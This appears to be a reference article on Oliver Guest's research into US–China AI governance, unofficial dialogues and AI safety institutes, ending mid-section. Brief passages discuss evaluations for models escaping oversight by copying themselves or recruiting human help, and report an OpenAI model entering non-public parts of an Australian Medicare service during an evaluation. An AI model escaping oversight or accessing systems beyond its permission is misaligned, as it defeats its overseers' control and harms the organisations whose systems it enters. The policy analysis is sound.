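# Oliver Guest on China's AI safety governance and US–China dialogue

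## Oliver Guest's career and how the United States and China govern AI

Oliver Guest researches the international governance of artificial intelligence. He has written mainly about how the United States and China could work together to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, and about the institutions in each country that might do so. According to *Oliver Guest*, his staff profile at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), he took a BA in modern languages at Cambridge and an MA in security studies at Germany's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy, where he specialised in emerging technologies and graduated top of his cohort. At IAPS, a think tank, he worked on international governance and China and came to lead the International Strategy team. By July 2026 he had moved to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for research on the risks of advanced AI.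 Karson Elmgren, a former colleague who now runs the IAPS team, reported the move in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a post written with Clarissa Koh.

Guest nearly always wrote with co-authors. IAPS lists most of his main publications, which are, in rough order:

- *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), with Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis, Renan Araujo and others
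- *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (October 2024), with Renan Araujo and Kristina Fort
- *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (autumn 2024), a survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American institutes
- *Key Questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (November 2024), a commentary ahead of the network's San Francisco meeting
- *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Governance Gap* (around the end of 2024), a joint paper for the research organisation RAND
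- *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, with a team under researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative
- *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, with Renan Araujo, Joe O'Brien and others
- *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, with Oscar Delaney
- *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (June 2025), with Scott Singer and Karson Elmgren

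He also wrote about how experts from the two countries can hold unofficial talks on AI risk.

### Basic concepts

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of very large-scale harm from advanced AI. Such harm could come from an accident or from misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to help with a weapon. It could also come from loss of control, when people can no longer direct or stop an advanced AI system.

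Diplomats call official talks between governments track I. In a track II dialogue, people from rival countries meet unofficially and speak for themselves. They can therefore raise ideas that would seem to commit a government if a serving official raised them, but they cannot promise anything. Guest's work has terms for two risks of such meetings. Proliferation is the spread of information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) abilities. A researcher may cause it by explaining a training method to a foreign counterpart. Unintended capabilities disclosure is the release, against a government's wishes, of information about how capable its country's offensive or dual-use AI is. This happens when a researcher lets slip how well a military model performs, even if nobody could build anything from the remark.

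An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that works on the safety of advanced AI. Much of its work is safety evaluations, which test whether an AI system has dangerous abilities or tends to use them. Britain founded its institute in 2023 because, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, developers' own safety research followed no common standard and only governments could run tests that touch on national security, since those tests require access to very sensitive knowledge. Guest and his co-authors use "Chinese AISI counterpart" for a government-linked Chinese institution that does similar work. In February 2025 China launched an official counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which is a network of existing institutions.

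At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a group of AI companies pledged to publish safety frameworks as part of the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which levels of risk trigger which protective measures.

Chinese statements on AI safety are hard to interpret in translation because Mandarin has a single word, ānquán (安全), for both "safety" and "security". An official who speaks of AI ānquán may mean accidents with powerful systems, attacks by hackers or politically dangerous text, and often only the context shows which. English-speaking governments have recently emphasised the distinction. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note now at the top of Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, though the change almost disappears in Mandarin. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards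 and Innovation (CAISI). China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* treats such renaming as a real change of policy, arguing that "safety" implies a danger that countries share and "security" implies an advantage for one country to maximise.

### The events of 2023

Diplomats began to discuss catastrophic AI risk in 2023, the year Guest began to publish on it. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did several Chinese academics. In October Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles for international cooperation on AI that gives the United Nations a large role. Two weeks later Britain held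 the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm," as Ilott and Leung note. The two governments agreed the same month on the need for formal bilateral talks, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Their officials met in Geneva six months later.

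### The RAND comparison

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Governance Gap* is about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the language models behind chatbots. According to IAPS's summary, the paper identifies three differences between the United States and China that matter to policymakers: the focus of domestic regulation, its key principles, and the approach to international governance.

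Chinese regulation focuses on what text a model may produce, while US regulation focuses on what a model could help somebody do. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, China's main regulation for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, requires providers and users to "adhere to core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites subversion or damages the national image. In the same year, the US government created reporting requirements for "dual-use foundation models", a category that RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* compares to the European Union's class of models with potential systemic risk. A Chinese company could in principle comply with the content rules without anyone having tested whether its model can help with biological weapons. An American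 company could meet its reporting duty and still sell a chatbot that would discuss any political subject.

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that information control was a central goal of all three of China's early regulations on algorithms and AI, but that the regulations also cover much else, which qualifies the contrast. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms bar excessive price discrimination and protect workers whose shifts an algorithm sets. The 2022 rules on synthetic media require conspicuous labels. Much of this resembles EU consumer protection law.

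The two countries' principles differ most clearly on whether developers need permission to offer AI to the public. A company that wants to offer generative AI to the Chinese public must first register under the Interim Measures, a process known as dà móxíng bèi'àn and described in a Lawfare article as "a regulatory prerequisite for market access." American developers needed no such clearance. The US AI Safety Institute arranged to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic through agreements signed in August 2024, which either company could have declined.

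Abroad, China has favoured forums open to every state. According to War on the Rocks, the 2023 initiative was the first of several multilateral proposals, followed by a capacity-building plan in 2024 and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025, and these proposals have strengthened China's diplomatic position in developing countries. It describes Washington as wary of such forums. The United States preferred to work with a smaller group of partners, and in November 2024 it hosted the new network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco.

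Drawing on the paper, IAPS suggests that the two countries may need to cooperate on the safety and security risks of general-purpose AI, and that understanding their differences might help with the obstacles. This leaves open how much each difference hinders cooperation. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems, which Sandia National Laboratories rate as the most significant result of the bilateral talks. All three differences existed at the time, but Chinese censorship and the American preference for voluntary rules had no bearing on the agreement because both governments command their own nuclear forces. The difference over permission is probably the one that would matter for an agreement on what private companies may train or release, because a government with no legal authority over its developers cannot promise much on their behalf.

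### How the comparison stands in 2026

That difference has also changed the most, because American policy has shifted. Donald Trump revoked the Biden-era requirements on 20 January 2025. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", that PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares to the mandatory rule he had scrapped. The comparison is loose, since the earlier rule required companies to report to the government, while the new order invites them to hand over the model itself. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a signing ceremony because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Elmgren and Koh attribute his change of mind to Anthropic's limited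 release of Mythos, a model unusually good at exploiting software flaws.

Under the executive order described in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, federal agencies must build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities and decide what level of ability makes a system a "covered frontier model". A developer may then ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any release to trusted partners, whom the two sides choose together. Nothing in the order may be read as creating a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Even so, Skadden, a law firm, advised developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

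Companies' cooperation soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October). The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations.

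Critics with different concerns both describe the framework as a form of licensing. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the controls will slow American innovation and hand sales to Chinese rivals. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank, says the framework is voluntary "in name only." Outsiders cannot easily check because the administration has not released the framework. Officials finalised it in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that by early November officials were declining to produce key documents, despite an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project,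 a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

In both countries, the strongest models now go through the government before they reach the public. China's registration rule is a published regulation that covers all generative AI services offered to the public, regardless of capability. The American practice affects a handful of the most capable models, under unpublished criteria. American developers are also subject to state laws. Pillsbury (2026) notes that New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, and that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state legislation.

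The two countries' difference in regulatory focus has narrowed less, and China is the one that has moved. Its leaders speak far more directly about loss of control than they did in 2023. At the 2026 World AI Forum, Xi called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the speech, but it collects encouraging statements and so is a poor guide to how typical they are. There are also firmer signs. Elmgren and Koh point out that China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan placed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the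 Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*.

It is hard to say how far this brings China towards the American concern with dangerous abilities. The November announcement is a statement of intent, and the double meaning of ānquán allows "safety" standards to deal largely with content and data. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* makes the optimistic case that both countries are converging on tests for extreme risks before release. Its main Chinese example is a framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI, along with standards from the technical committee TC260 that "point in the same direction." But the framework binds only the lab. Chinese law has had a compulsory checkpoint since 2023, but it was built around content, and the content rules remain in force.

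The United States and China disagree as much as ever about the United Nations' role in governing AI. At the Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. The United States has become less supportive of international governance since it signed the Bletchley declaration, but China was already promoting its own global initiative in October 2023. China Focus is therefore at most half right to say that the two countries have reversed their roles of two years earlier.

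Elmgren and Koh report that after Trump's visit to Beijing in 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of talks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* gives reasons to doubt that the dialogue will achieve much: the 2024 round in Geneva made no meaningful progress, and Foreign Ministry officials, rather than technical experts, led the Chinese delegation. US controls on models may also make the talks harder, because the June restrictions applied to foreign users and Chinese negotiators have long objected to US export controls on chips. Stricter US rules give Washington more to offer in an agreement about what companies release, but those rules are partly aimed at China.

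## How to hold unofficial US–China talks on AI risk

Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) wrote *International AI safety dialogues* as a guide for people who organise, fund or chair unofficial talks on AI risk. They hoped that the experts who attended would learn from the talks and influence their own institutions, and that the meetings might lead to deeper cooperation, such as a treaty. The guide focuses on meetings where technical experts from at least the United States and China, none of them representing a government, discuss AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

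Hardly anyone had studied such meetings, so the authors combined three sources of evidence: comparable events, handbooks on track II diplomacy, and their own experience of AI governance. They chose three events:

- The Pugwash Conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain from 1957 to discuss nuclear arms control. Historians credit them with contributing to the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.
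- At the Asilomar Conference in 1975, scientists suggested safety guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different sources. The US National Institutes of Health adopted recommendations from its summary statement.
- A series of workshops on AI ethics and governance has brought together Eastern and Western participants since 2019, though without a focus on catastrophic risk.

### Advice for organisers

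Organisers need to be neutral and to look neutral. Pugwash took a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom Americans saw as biased towards communism, and this seems to have damaged its credibility in the United States. Guest and his co-authors therefore recommend foundations with no strong tie to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish view of the countries attending. They also lean towards inviting people from third countries, so that participants think less about which of the two powers is winning. But most countries with leading AI researchers are American allies, whose presence could make a meeting seem skewed against China.

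The authors want participants to work on shared problems instead of negotiating. Technical questions suit this because they more often have a right answer. Participants should also know how little influence some of their counterparts have. Otherwise, trust will suffer when a company does the opposite of what its employee said in the talks. A good chair can help too. Peter Jones, who wrote one of the handbooks, once worked with two groups that each thought their own side's politics were messy and the other side's were orderly, so each waited for the other to act first. He broke the deadlock by pointing this out.

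The authors favour the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. They are less sure about hiding who attended, and the precedents conflict. The Johnson administration avoided Pugwash for fear of being accused of dealing with communist stooges, which suggests that publicity can harm the people involved. But Paul Berg, Asilomar's main organiser, thought that inviting journalists had made its conclusions more legitimate. As a compromise, the authors suggest naming only attendees who would benefit from being named. They also suggest publishing a joint statement, since developers in each country may neglect safety if they believe that nobody in the other country cares about it.

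More practical advice includes meeting in a fairly neutral place, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and writing a glossary of technical terms. A shared glossary seems to have helped US–China cooperation on nuclear security, and ānquán would be an obvious first entry in an AI glossary.

Guest and his co-authors acknowledge that their evidence is weak. Their search for precedents was not systematic, and they had little experience of AI safety dialogues themselves. Few Chinese scientists took part in Pugwash, and only 12 of Asilomar's 139 participants came from institutions outside the United States and its allies. The handbooks mostly concern violent conflicts, often within a single country. Pugwash and Asilomar are famous because people think they worked, and without comparing them with dialogues that failed, nobody can tell which of their practices mattered.

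### How talks could do harm

When people hear that AI could cause a catastrophe, they also learn that it could be extremely powerful, and some may conclude that their own country should build it faster. Guest and his co-authors say they had repeatedly seen people react this way. They advise chairs to keep the discussion on safety and away from military uses, because talking about those encourages competitive thinking.

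Talks could also weaken the standing of the people who attend. Outsiders may accuse them of consorting with an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission, as happened to some Pugwash figures. The authors suggest stating that everyone speaks only for themselves and inviting people with a range of views about the other countries.

Finally, participants might reveal how to build more capable AI. The authors thought this risk was easy to exaggerate, because researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it, and American and Chinese participants are likely to be especially careful with each other.

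### The chances of an agreement

In *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (Guest, 2023), Guest had already estimated how likely a treaty-like agreement was. He imagined an agreement called CHARTS, under which the United States, China and perhaps others would regulate training runs, the huge computations that produce new AI models. He believed it would be impossible until policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and probably the general public too, had a "risk awareness moment", when concern about extreme risks becomes high enough to make extreme measures possible.

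Guest put the chance of serious negotiations at about 40%, assuming that elites and the public in both countries had reached that point and that effective altruists and longtermists, members of overlapping movements active in AI safety, pushed hard for an agreement. He multiplied two guesses, a 60% chance of overcoming obstacles such as Washington's possible refusal to deal with Beijing at all, and a 70% chance of avoiding bargaining failures such as a refusal to accept adequate verification. He had found no good historical base rate for either.

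Guest had more data on how long negotiations take. Five groups of past agreements, mostly on security, took a weighted average of 4.5 years to negotiate. Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries averaged 9.4 years; without them, the overall average would be about 3.3. Guest settled on four years from the risk awareness moments to a signature, with a 90% interval of two to eight, mainly because he expected frightened governments to hurry. He left open whether that would be soon enough. A follow-up from the Bristol AI Safety Centre, *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS*, put the chance of having enough time at 40% or more.

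Nobody can score these forecasts yet because their conditions probably haven't been met. The dialogues have a similar purpose to one of Guest's suggestions for the meantime, which was to build an informed consensus about the risk of misaligned AI among technical experts, particularly in the United States and China.

### Topics that are unlikely to leak secrets

Six months after the guide appeared, Guest and Williams (2024) published *Topics for track IIs*, which looked for subjects that experts could usefully discuss with little risk of proliferation or of unintentionally disclosing capabilities. The guide had played down this danger, but Guest and Williams chose these two risks because they expected them to worry policymakers most.

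Participants might disclose a country's abilities on purpose to build trust, or by accident while describing where companies are investing. A rival could then attack a known weakness, or act more boldly because it is less uncertain about what it faces.

Guest and Williams judge a topic by whether people can discuss it without sharing non-public technical details, which could cause proliferation, or disclosing non-public information about what anyone's AI can do. They apply this test to seven themes.

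| Theme | Lower-risk topics | Where the risk rises |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' practices | How to run risk assessments and outside audits; safety frameworks | Revealing that a developer has begun testing for a particular danger, which suggests its models may pose it |
| National rules | Lessons from regulation, such as whether to have one regulator or several | A government's intentions for AI |
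| International governance | New institutions; "red lines" that no developer should cross | Evidence from unreleased models about which dangers are coming |
| Non-proliferation to third countries | Norms for publishing research; joint bodies like those for nuclear technology | Details of how developers protect their models from theft |
| How catastrophes could happen | Published research on accidents and misuse | Problems seen in unreleased models |
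| Technical safety methods | Keeping AI systems safe when they interact; stopping them from seeking power; detecting anomalies | Methods that also make AI more useful |
| Safety evaluations | Auditors' access and independence; tests for escaping oversight | Tests for offensive abilities |

Two technical methods illustrate the test. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers more like the ones those people prefer. This makes a model easier to steer and so arguably safer, but also more useful for any purpose, including a military one. Anomaly detection flags unusual inputs or behaviour. It works mainly as a safeguard and may slow a system down with false alarms, so a rival who learned about it would gain little offensive power. The distinction is sound, but human feedback is a weak example because researchers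 published the basic method in 2017. Talks could leak only unpublished details about how to do it well.

Guest and Williams similarly distinguish safety evaluations that are riskier to share from those that are safer. Testers checking whether a model could help with a biological weapon often have to coax the ability out of it, so explaining the test may also explain how to obtain the ability. Other tests look for signs of a model escaping oversight, such as copying itself to a server its developer does not control. An AI that obeys nobody would be hard for a rival to use as a weapon, and each country benefits if the other notices the danger.

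That line has become harder to draw. The authors already conceded that tests of a model's independence could help people build better AI agents. A model can also need to hack in order to escape, and hacking is an offensive ability. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. A full explanation of how to test for such behaviour would probably teach a rival something about cyberattacks.

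### Would leaks speed up an AI race?

If a leak led a rival to race harder, developers might neglect safety, and the harm would go beyond national security. Guest and Williams do not assume that leaks would have this effect. Using a formal model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more information about rivals' abilities makes a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later used another model and found this only where a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning. Both models rest on strong assumptions, such as that each developer behaves as a single rational actor.

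The effect also depends on what rivals believed before the leak. Accurate information would calm a country that may be racing because it overestimates its opponent, but it might cause a country that underestimates its opponent to speed up. The authors suspect that governments tend to overestimate, because security agencies plan for the worst, but they note that ChatGPT seems to have surprised many governments. They conclude that national security is a much stronger reason to worry about disclosure than racing is.

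### Objections to the brief

American policymakers sometimes complain that the United States has to make concessions to China just to get talks. Guest and Williams mention this complaint in a footnote and accept that it could leave readers sceptical even if every topic on their list is safe. The objection seems weaker for track II meetings than for official ones, because professors and engineers can't offer concessions on tariffs or export controls.

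The objection that safety methods often improve capabilities is harder to answer. The authors admit that many technical safety insights probably contribute at least a little to proliferation, and the three research areas they recommend are exceptions. Rivals have nonetheless cooperated on sensitive technical work before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked on ways to verify nuclear agreements. It identifies verification methods and shared protocols as suitable areas for cooperation on AI.

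The brief's largest gap is that Guest and Williams deliberately do not ask how much safety benefit would justify a leak of a given size, although they repeatedly note that talks would be more productive if participants could describe unreleased models. An organiser who followed the list strictly might hold a meeting that was harmless but covered only what everyone had already read. The brief is most useful for showing a nervous government or employer that there is plenty to discuss safely, but it is no guide to which subject matters most.

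*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, a January 2025 report by Saad Siddiqui and others from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, chose topics by looking for common ground in more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries. It found overlapping concerns about reliability and transparency, among other things. This method shows which topics both sides might accept, which the brief mostly leaves to guesswork. But similar wording can hide different aims, especially where a Chinese text says ānquán, which can mean either safety or security. A subject on which both sides agree may also still be risky to discuss in detail.

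### The official talks

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, less than two weeks after the brief appeared. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the talks led to little. The dialogue that China announced after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 has gone further.

Officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) gives Bessent's favourable account, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as part of trade consultations. That setting strengthens the complaint about concessions, since negotiators could exchange progress on AI for something else.

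Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' texts. The White House calls the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text calls it the AI Dialogue. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and China promised one "in November".

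It is unclear whether officials held a separate November round. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI on the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Five days later, Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month.

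The topics expected on the agenda all fit themes listed in Guest and Williams's brief. Bessent wanted to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the Chinese side, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that it expected officials to discuss how to grade AI risks, which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, and how to involve more countries.

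The hard part will be working out the details. Washington is interested in keeping powerful models from non-state actors, which leads towards tests for hacking and weapons knowledge, the tests the brief treats as riskiest to share. Guest and Williams were also unsure how far Beijing would support non-proliferation. China worries about criminals and terrorists using AI, but its Global AI Governance Initiative gives all countries an equal right to develop it.

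The main item missing from the seven themes is a US–China channel for AI incidents, which Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh proposed in their IAPS post after Guest had left. They cite China's national emergency plan, which suggests that Beijing already has a domestic category for such incidents. EconoTimes found that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the official channel, what counts as an incident or what should follow an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Yuyuan Tantian called for deadlines, rules on what to share and consequences for failing to report.

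An alert would also disclose capabilities, since a government that reports an escaped model admits that it has a model able to escape. A deliberate disclosure falls outside the brief's definition of a leak, but it still gives both governments a reason to report late or not at all. Unofficial experts could help by using invented cases to work out reporting thresholds, so that no one has to admit to a real case.

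## AI safety institutes, their network and similar bodies in China

To compare how they test AI models, American and Chinese officials first have to know who does the testing in each country. In three papers from October and November 2024, Guest and his co-authors described the new AI safety institutes, looked for Chinese bodies doing similar work, and advised the institutes on how to run their international network.

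### The first wave of institutes

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, counted seven jurisdictions with something like an AI safety institute. They grouped three as a "first wave" that shares one model: Britain and the United States, which announced their institutes in November 2023, and Japan, which followed in February 2024. These institutes are part of government, rely mainly on technical staff and deal only with the safety of the most advanced AI systems. They have no power to regulate, which Araujo, Fort and Guest mostly see as an advantage because an agency with no enforcement duties can stay small and avoid political fights. They left the EU AI Office out of the first wave because, although it does similar testing, it also enforces the EU's AI Act.

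The institutes have three main functions. The first is research, such as British work on "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The second is standards, where the American institute had the advantage of being part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The third is cooperation, which includes agreements with companies, the AI summits and an international scientific report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Safety evaluations matter to all three. Researchers have to invent the tests, standards bodies can turn them into common procedures, and governments can use the results as a common basis for discussion.

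The British, American and Japanese institutes were at very different stages, so descriptions of the "first wave" largely covered what Britain was doing and what the other two might do. Britain's institute had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff. Only the British institute had published much about actual evaluations, which tested models for help with cyberattacks, expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, the ability to act autonomously, and how easily users could get round safeguards. The American institute had detailed plans, and Japan's had said it would do no research and development of its own.

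### Criticisms of the model

Some critics thought the institutes' focus was too narrow. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that developers can game the tests and that the tests also reveal little about bias or about how a model affects people once it is in use. Others, especially in the United States, complained that any focus on safety would hold back innovation. Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes publish their priorities and explain the order. That might satisfy people who want other topics covered eventually, but it doesn't address the objection that the tests are weak.

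A second complaint was that the institutes duplicated work. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization already write standards, and each additional institute running the same general tests adds less than the one before. Rich countries had also set up all the institutes, outside the UN forums that China preferred. The authors reply that institutes could specialise. For example, Japan and the Netherlands, which matter to the chip supply chain, could work on governing computing power, while Britain and Canada did technical research. They add that some overlap is useful as an extra safeguard.

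The institutes' closeness to industry is harder to deal with. An institute without legal powers needs companies to hand over their models voluntarily, so it may treat them leniently. Politico reported in April 2024 that some companies had not given the British institute the access it wanted, but the institute denied this. Araujo and his co-authors recommend transparency and leaving regulation to other agencies, though they concede that putting technical experts and regulators in one agency could produce better rules. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a later paper that Guest co-wrote, discusses a related conflict of interest when companies design the tests for their own models. It proposes criteria for when governments, independent groups or the companies themselves should develop such tests.

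### The search for Chinese counterparts

CnAISDA did not yet exist in autumn 2024, so in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Guest and Elmgren (2024) looked for existing Chinese institutions that did the work of an AI safety institute, which they defined as research, standards and cooperation. They compared these institutions only with the British and American institutes, which had described their plans in most detail.

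They searched in three ways:

- They read a fixed set of English-language sources on Chinese AI governance: publications by the consultancy Concordia AI, a series by the Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan, and a chapter of a book by the legal scholar Angela Zhang.
- They searched Google and the Chinese engine Sogou in Mandarin for two translations of "AI safety institute", and for "AI safety" together with words for testing, standards and international cooperation.
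- They ran similar searches on Chinese government websites.

An institution then had to meet two criteria. First, it had to perform at least one of the three functions. If this was only a small part of its work, it had to show more than one sign of interest, such as several publications. Second, it had to belong to the government or have close links to it. Guest and Elmgren used this criterion because they wanted bodies that might influence policy and would be natural partners for a foreign government institute. It excluded most universities and companies, including some that do a lot of safety research.

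Five institutions looked most promising.

| Institution | What it is | Recommended for | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT (China Academy for Information and Communications Technology) | Think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Evaluations | Fangsheng, a platform for testing models |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Government-backed AI research institution | Research, evaluations and international cooperation | OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform; SALAD-Bench, a set of safety tests |
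| TC260 | Committee of the national standards body | Standards | A voluntary AI risk framework; guidance on testing generative AI |
| I-AIIG (Institute for AI International Governance) | Policy institute at Tsinghua University | International cooperation | A yearly international forum; track II dialogues |
| BAAI (Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence) | Government-backed institute that develops large models | International cooperation | AI safety sessions at its conference; the International Dialogues on AI Safety |

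CAICT had tested more than 60 models by March 2024. According to experts, companies take part largely because a good score helps them sell their products. CAICT's safety benchmark has 400,000 questions in Chinese. In the first round, CAICT asked eight models 7,343 questions and gave each model a "responsibility" score and a "safety" score. The responsibility score is the share of questions the model answered accurately and appropriately. The safety score also counts questions it refused to answer, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect safety score and a responsibility score of zero.

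Two of CAICT's categories, "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", might reflect concern about losing control of AI, but Guest and Elmgren could not establish what either category measures. The first may have been meant to test for power-seeking, since the Mandarin words for "rights" and "power" are homophones and CAICT's chart contained two obvious typing errors elsewhere. Guest and Elmgren think "rights" is more likely, because Chinese legal scholars use the same phrase about AI.

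Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench tests whether models will help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons or psychological manipulation, and another of the lab's papers checks whether they will explain how to make dangerous compounds. The case for the lab as a partner in international cooperation is weaker than the case for its testing. Guest and Elmgren knew of no international cooperation on safety that the lab had organised, and relied partly on their understanding that it intended to do more.

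I-AIIG does no technical research. Its value lies in its people, especially its head, Xue Lan, and its honorary president, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Both are well connected to Chinese policymakers and have spoken about extreme risks from AI.

### What FlagEval counts as safety

BAAI's testing platform, FlagEval, shows why a Chinese safety test may not measure what a British or American reader expects. It mainly evaluates models' capabilities, but it has a "Safety and values" section with 17 categories. Seven have ānquán in their Chinese names: homeland, economic, social, cyber, ideological, cultural and political security.

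Of those seven, the British and American institutes would most readily accept cyber security as safety. This category tests whether a model avoids producing content that could damage or expose computer systems. The political category penalises a model that "maliciously slanders" the Communist Party, and another covers content "harmful to the national image", in Guest and Elmgren's summary. The list also includes more familiar concerns, including crime, physical harm, privacy and discrimination, and a category for "family virtues" that covers thrifty housekeeping and respect for the elderly.

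A foreign institute would learn little from a single overall score, because a model might do well by refusing to write malicious code or by refusing to criticise the government. The institute would need the results for each category, and preferably the questions too.

FlagEval also had no tests of whether a model could copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to help it escape. This gap was not unique to China at the time, since the British institute was the only AISI that Guest and Elmgren knew to be developing such tests. BAAI's other activities suggest more concern about loss of control than FlagEval does. Its conferences have hosted researchers working on that problem, and it co-hosted a dialogue in Beijing whose joint statement warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks". This is presumably why Guest and Elmgren recommend BAAI for cooperation but not for evaluations.

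### Two bodies that are hard to work with

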